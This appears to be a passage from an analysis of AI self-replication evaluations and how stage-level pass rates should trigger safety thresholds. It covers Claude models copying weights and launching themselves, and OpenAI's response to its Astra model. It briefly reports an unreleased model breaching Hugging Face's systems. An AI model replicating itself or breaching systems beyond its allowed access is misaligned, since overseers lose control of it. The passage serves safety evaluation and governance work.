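The main objection to using stage results in thresholds is that they can trigger a threshold long before a model is dangerous. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in most RepliBench task families when allowed ten attempts. Opus 4, released the following month, completed the easier Palisade chain only 6% of the time. Anthropic also later said that its original trigger was too sensitive. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion because the trigger restricted it, but its reasoning is plausible.

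False alarms that lead straight to strict safeguards delay research and use extra computing power. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives an idea of how much, although it concerned hacking. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and by 18 August many of the model's research workloads were on hold until they could meet stricter security standards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

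The company also stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It did so partly because of the Astra finding and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Acting on the possibility had given the company a head start of more than three weeks. If the later tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, OpenAI would have taken on much of the same burden unnecessarily. It accepts this risk in its governance framework, where it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

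A second objection is that the choice of stages can change the verdict even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. In the earlier table, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both raise an alarm under the 20% rule. If the evaluators had combined the last two steps, starting the model and getting an answer from it, Opus 4 would have passed the combined step in 2 of 8 runs (25%) and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 32 (19%). Opus 4 would still raise an alarm, because its weakest step, copying the weights, has a pass rate of 23%. Opus 4.5 would not, although it is the better replicator.

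Dividing a chain into more stages generally makes each one look easier, because a combined stage can't succeed more often than any of its parts. Developers could therefore make a model appear safer by using a few broad stages, or more dangerous by using many small ones. They could reduce this problem by choosing the stages before testing and publishing the counts for each milestone. Even then, the small samples would leave Opus 4's verdict uncertain under both the 20% and 25% rules, because its 23% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 39%.

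Stage results also can't be used to predict how soon a bottleneck will disappear. If each model's weakest step had become perfect and nothing else had changed, the final success rate would have risen from 6% to about 24% for Opus 4 and from 16% to 70% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was one improvement away from replicating in most of its runs, although both models would have counted as safe under a 50% threshold. Opus 4.6 arrived three months later, but an improvement in the harness could have had a similar effect sooner, without a new model.

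This favours using the two kinds of result differently. Stage results can justify actions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as running more tests, trying a better harness or preparing safeguards. Repeated success on a realistic chain is a stronger reason to restrict a model, and so is a model no longer failing the last necessary stage that a safety argument relied on. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint worked much like the first use, since reaching it led to more testing rather than automatic restrictions. Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent checkpoint for replication.
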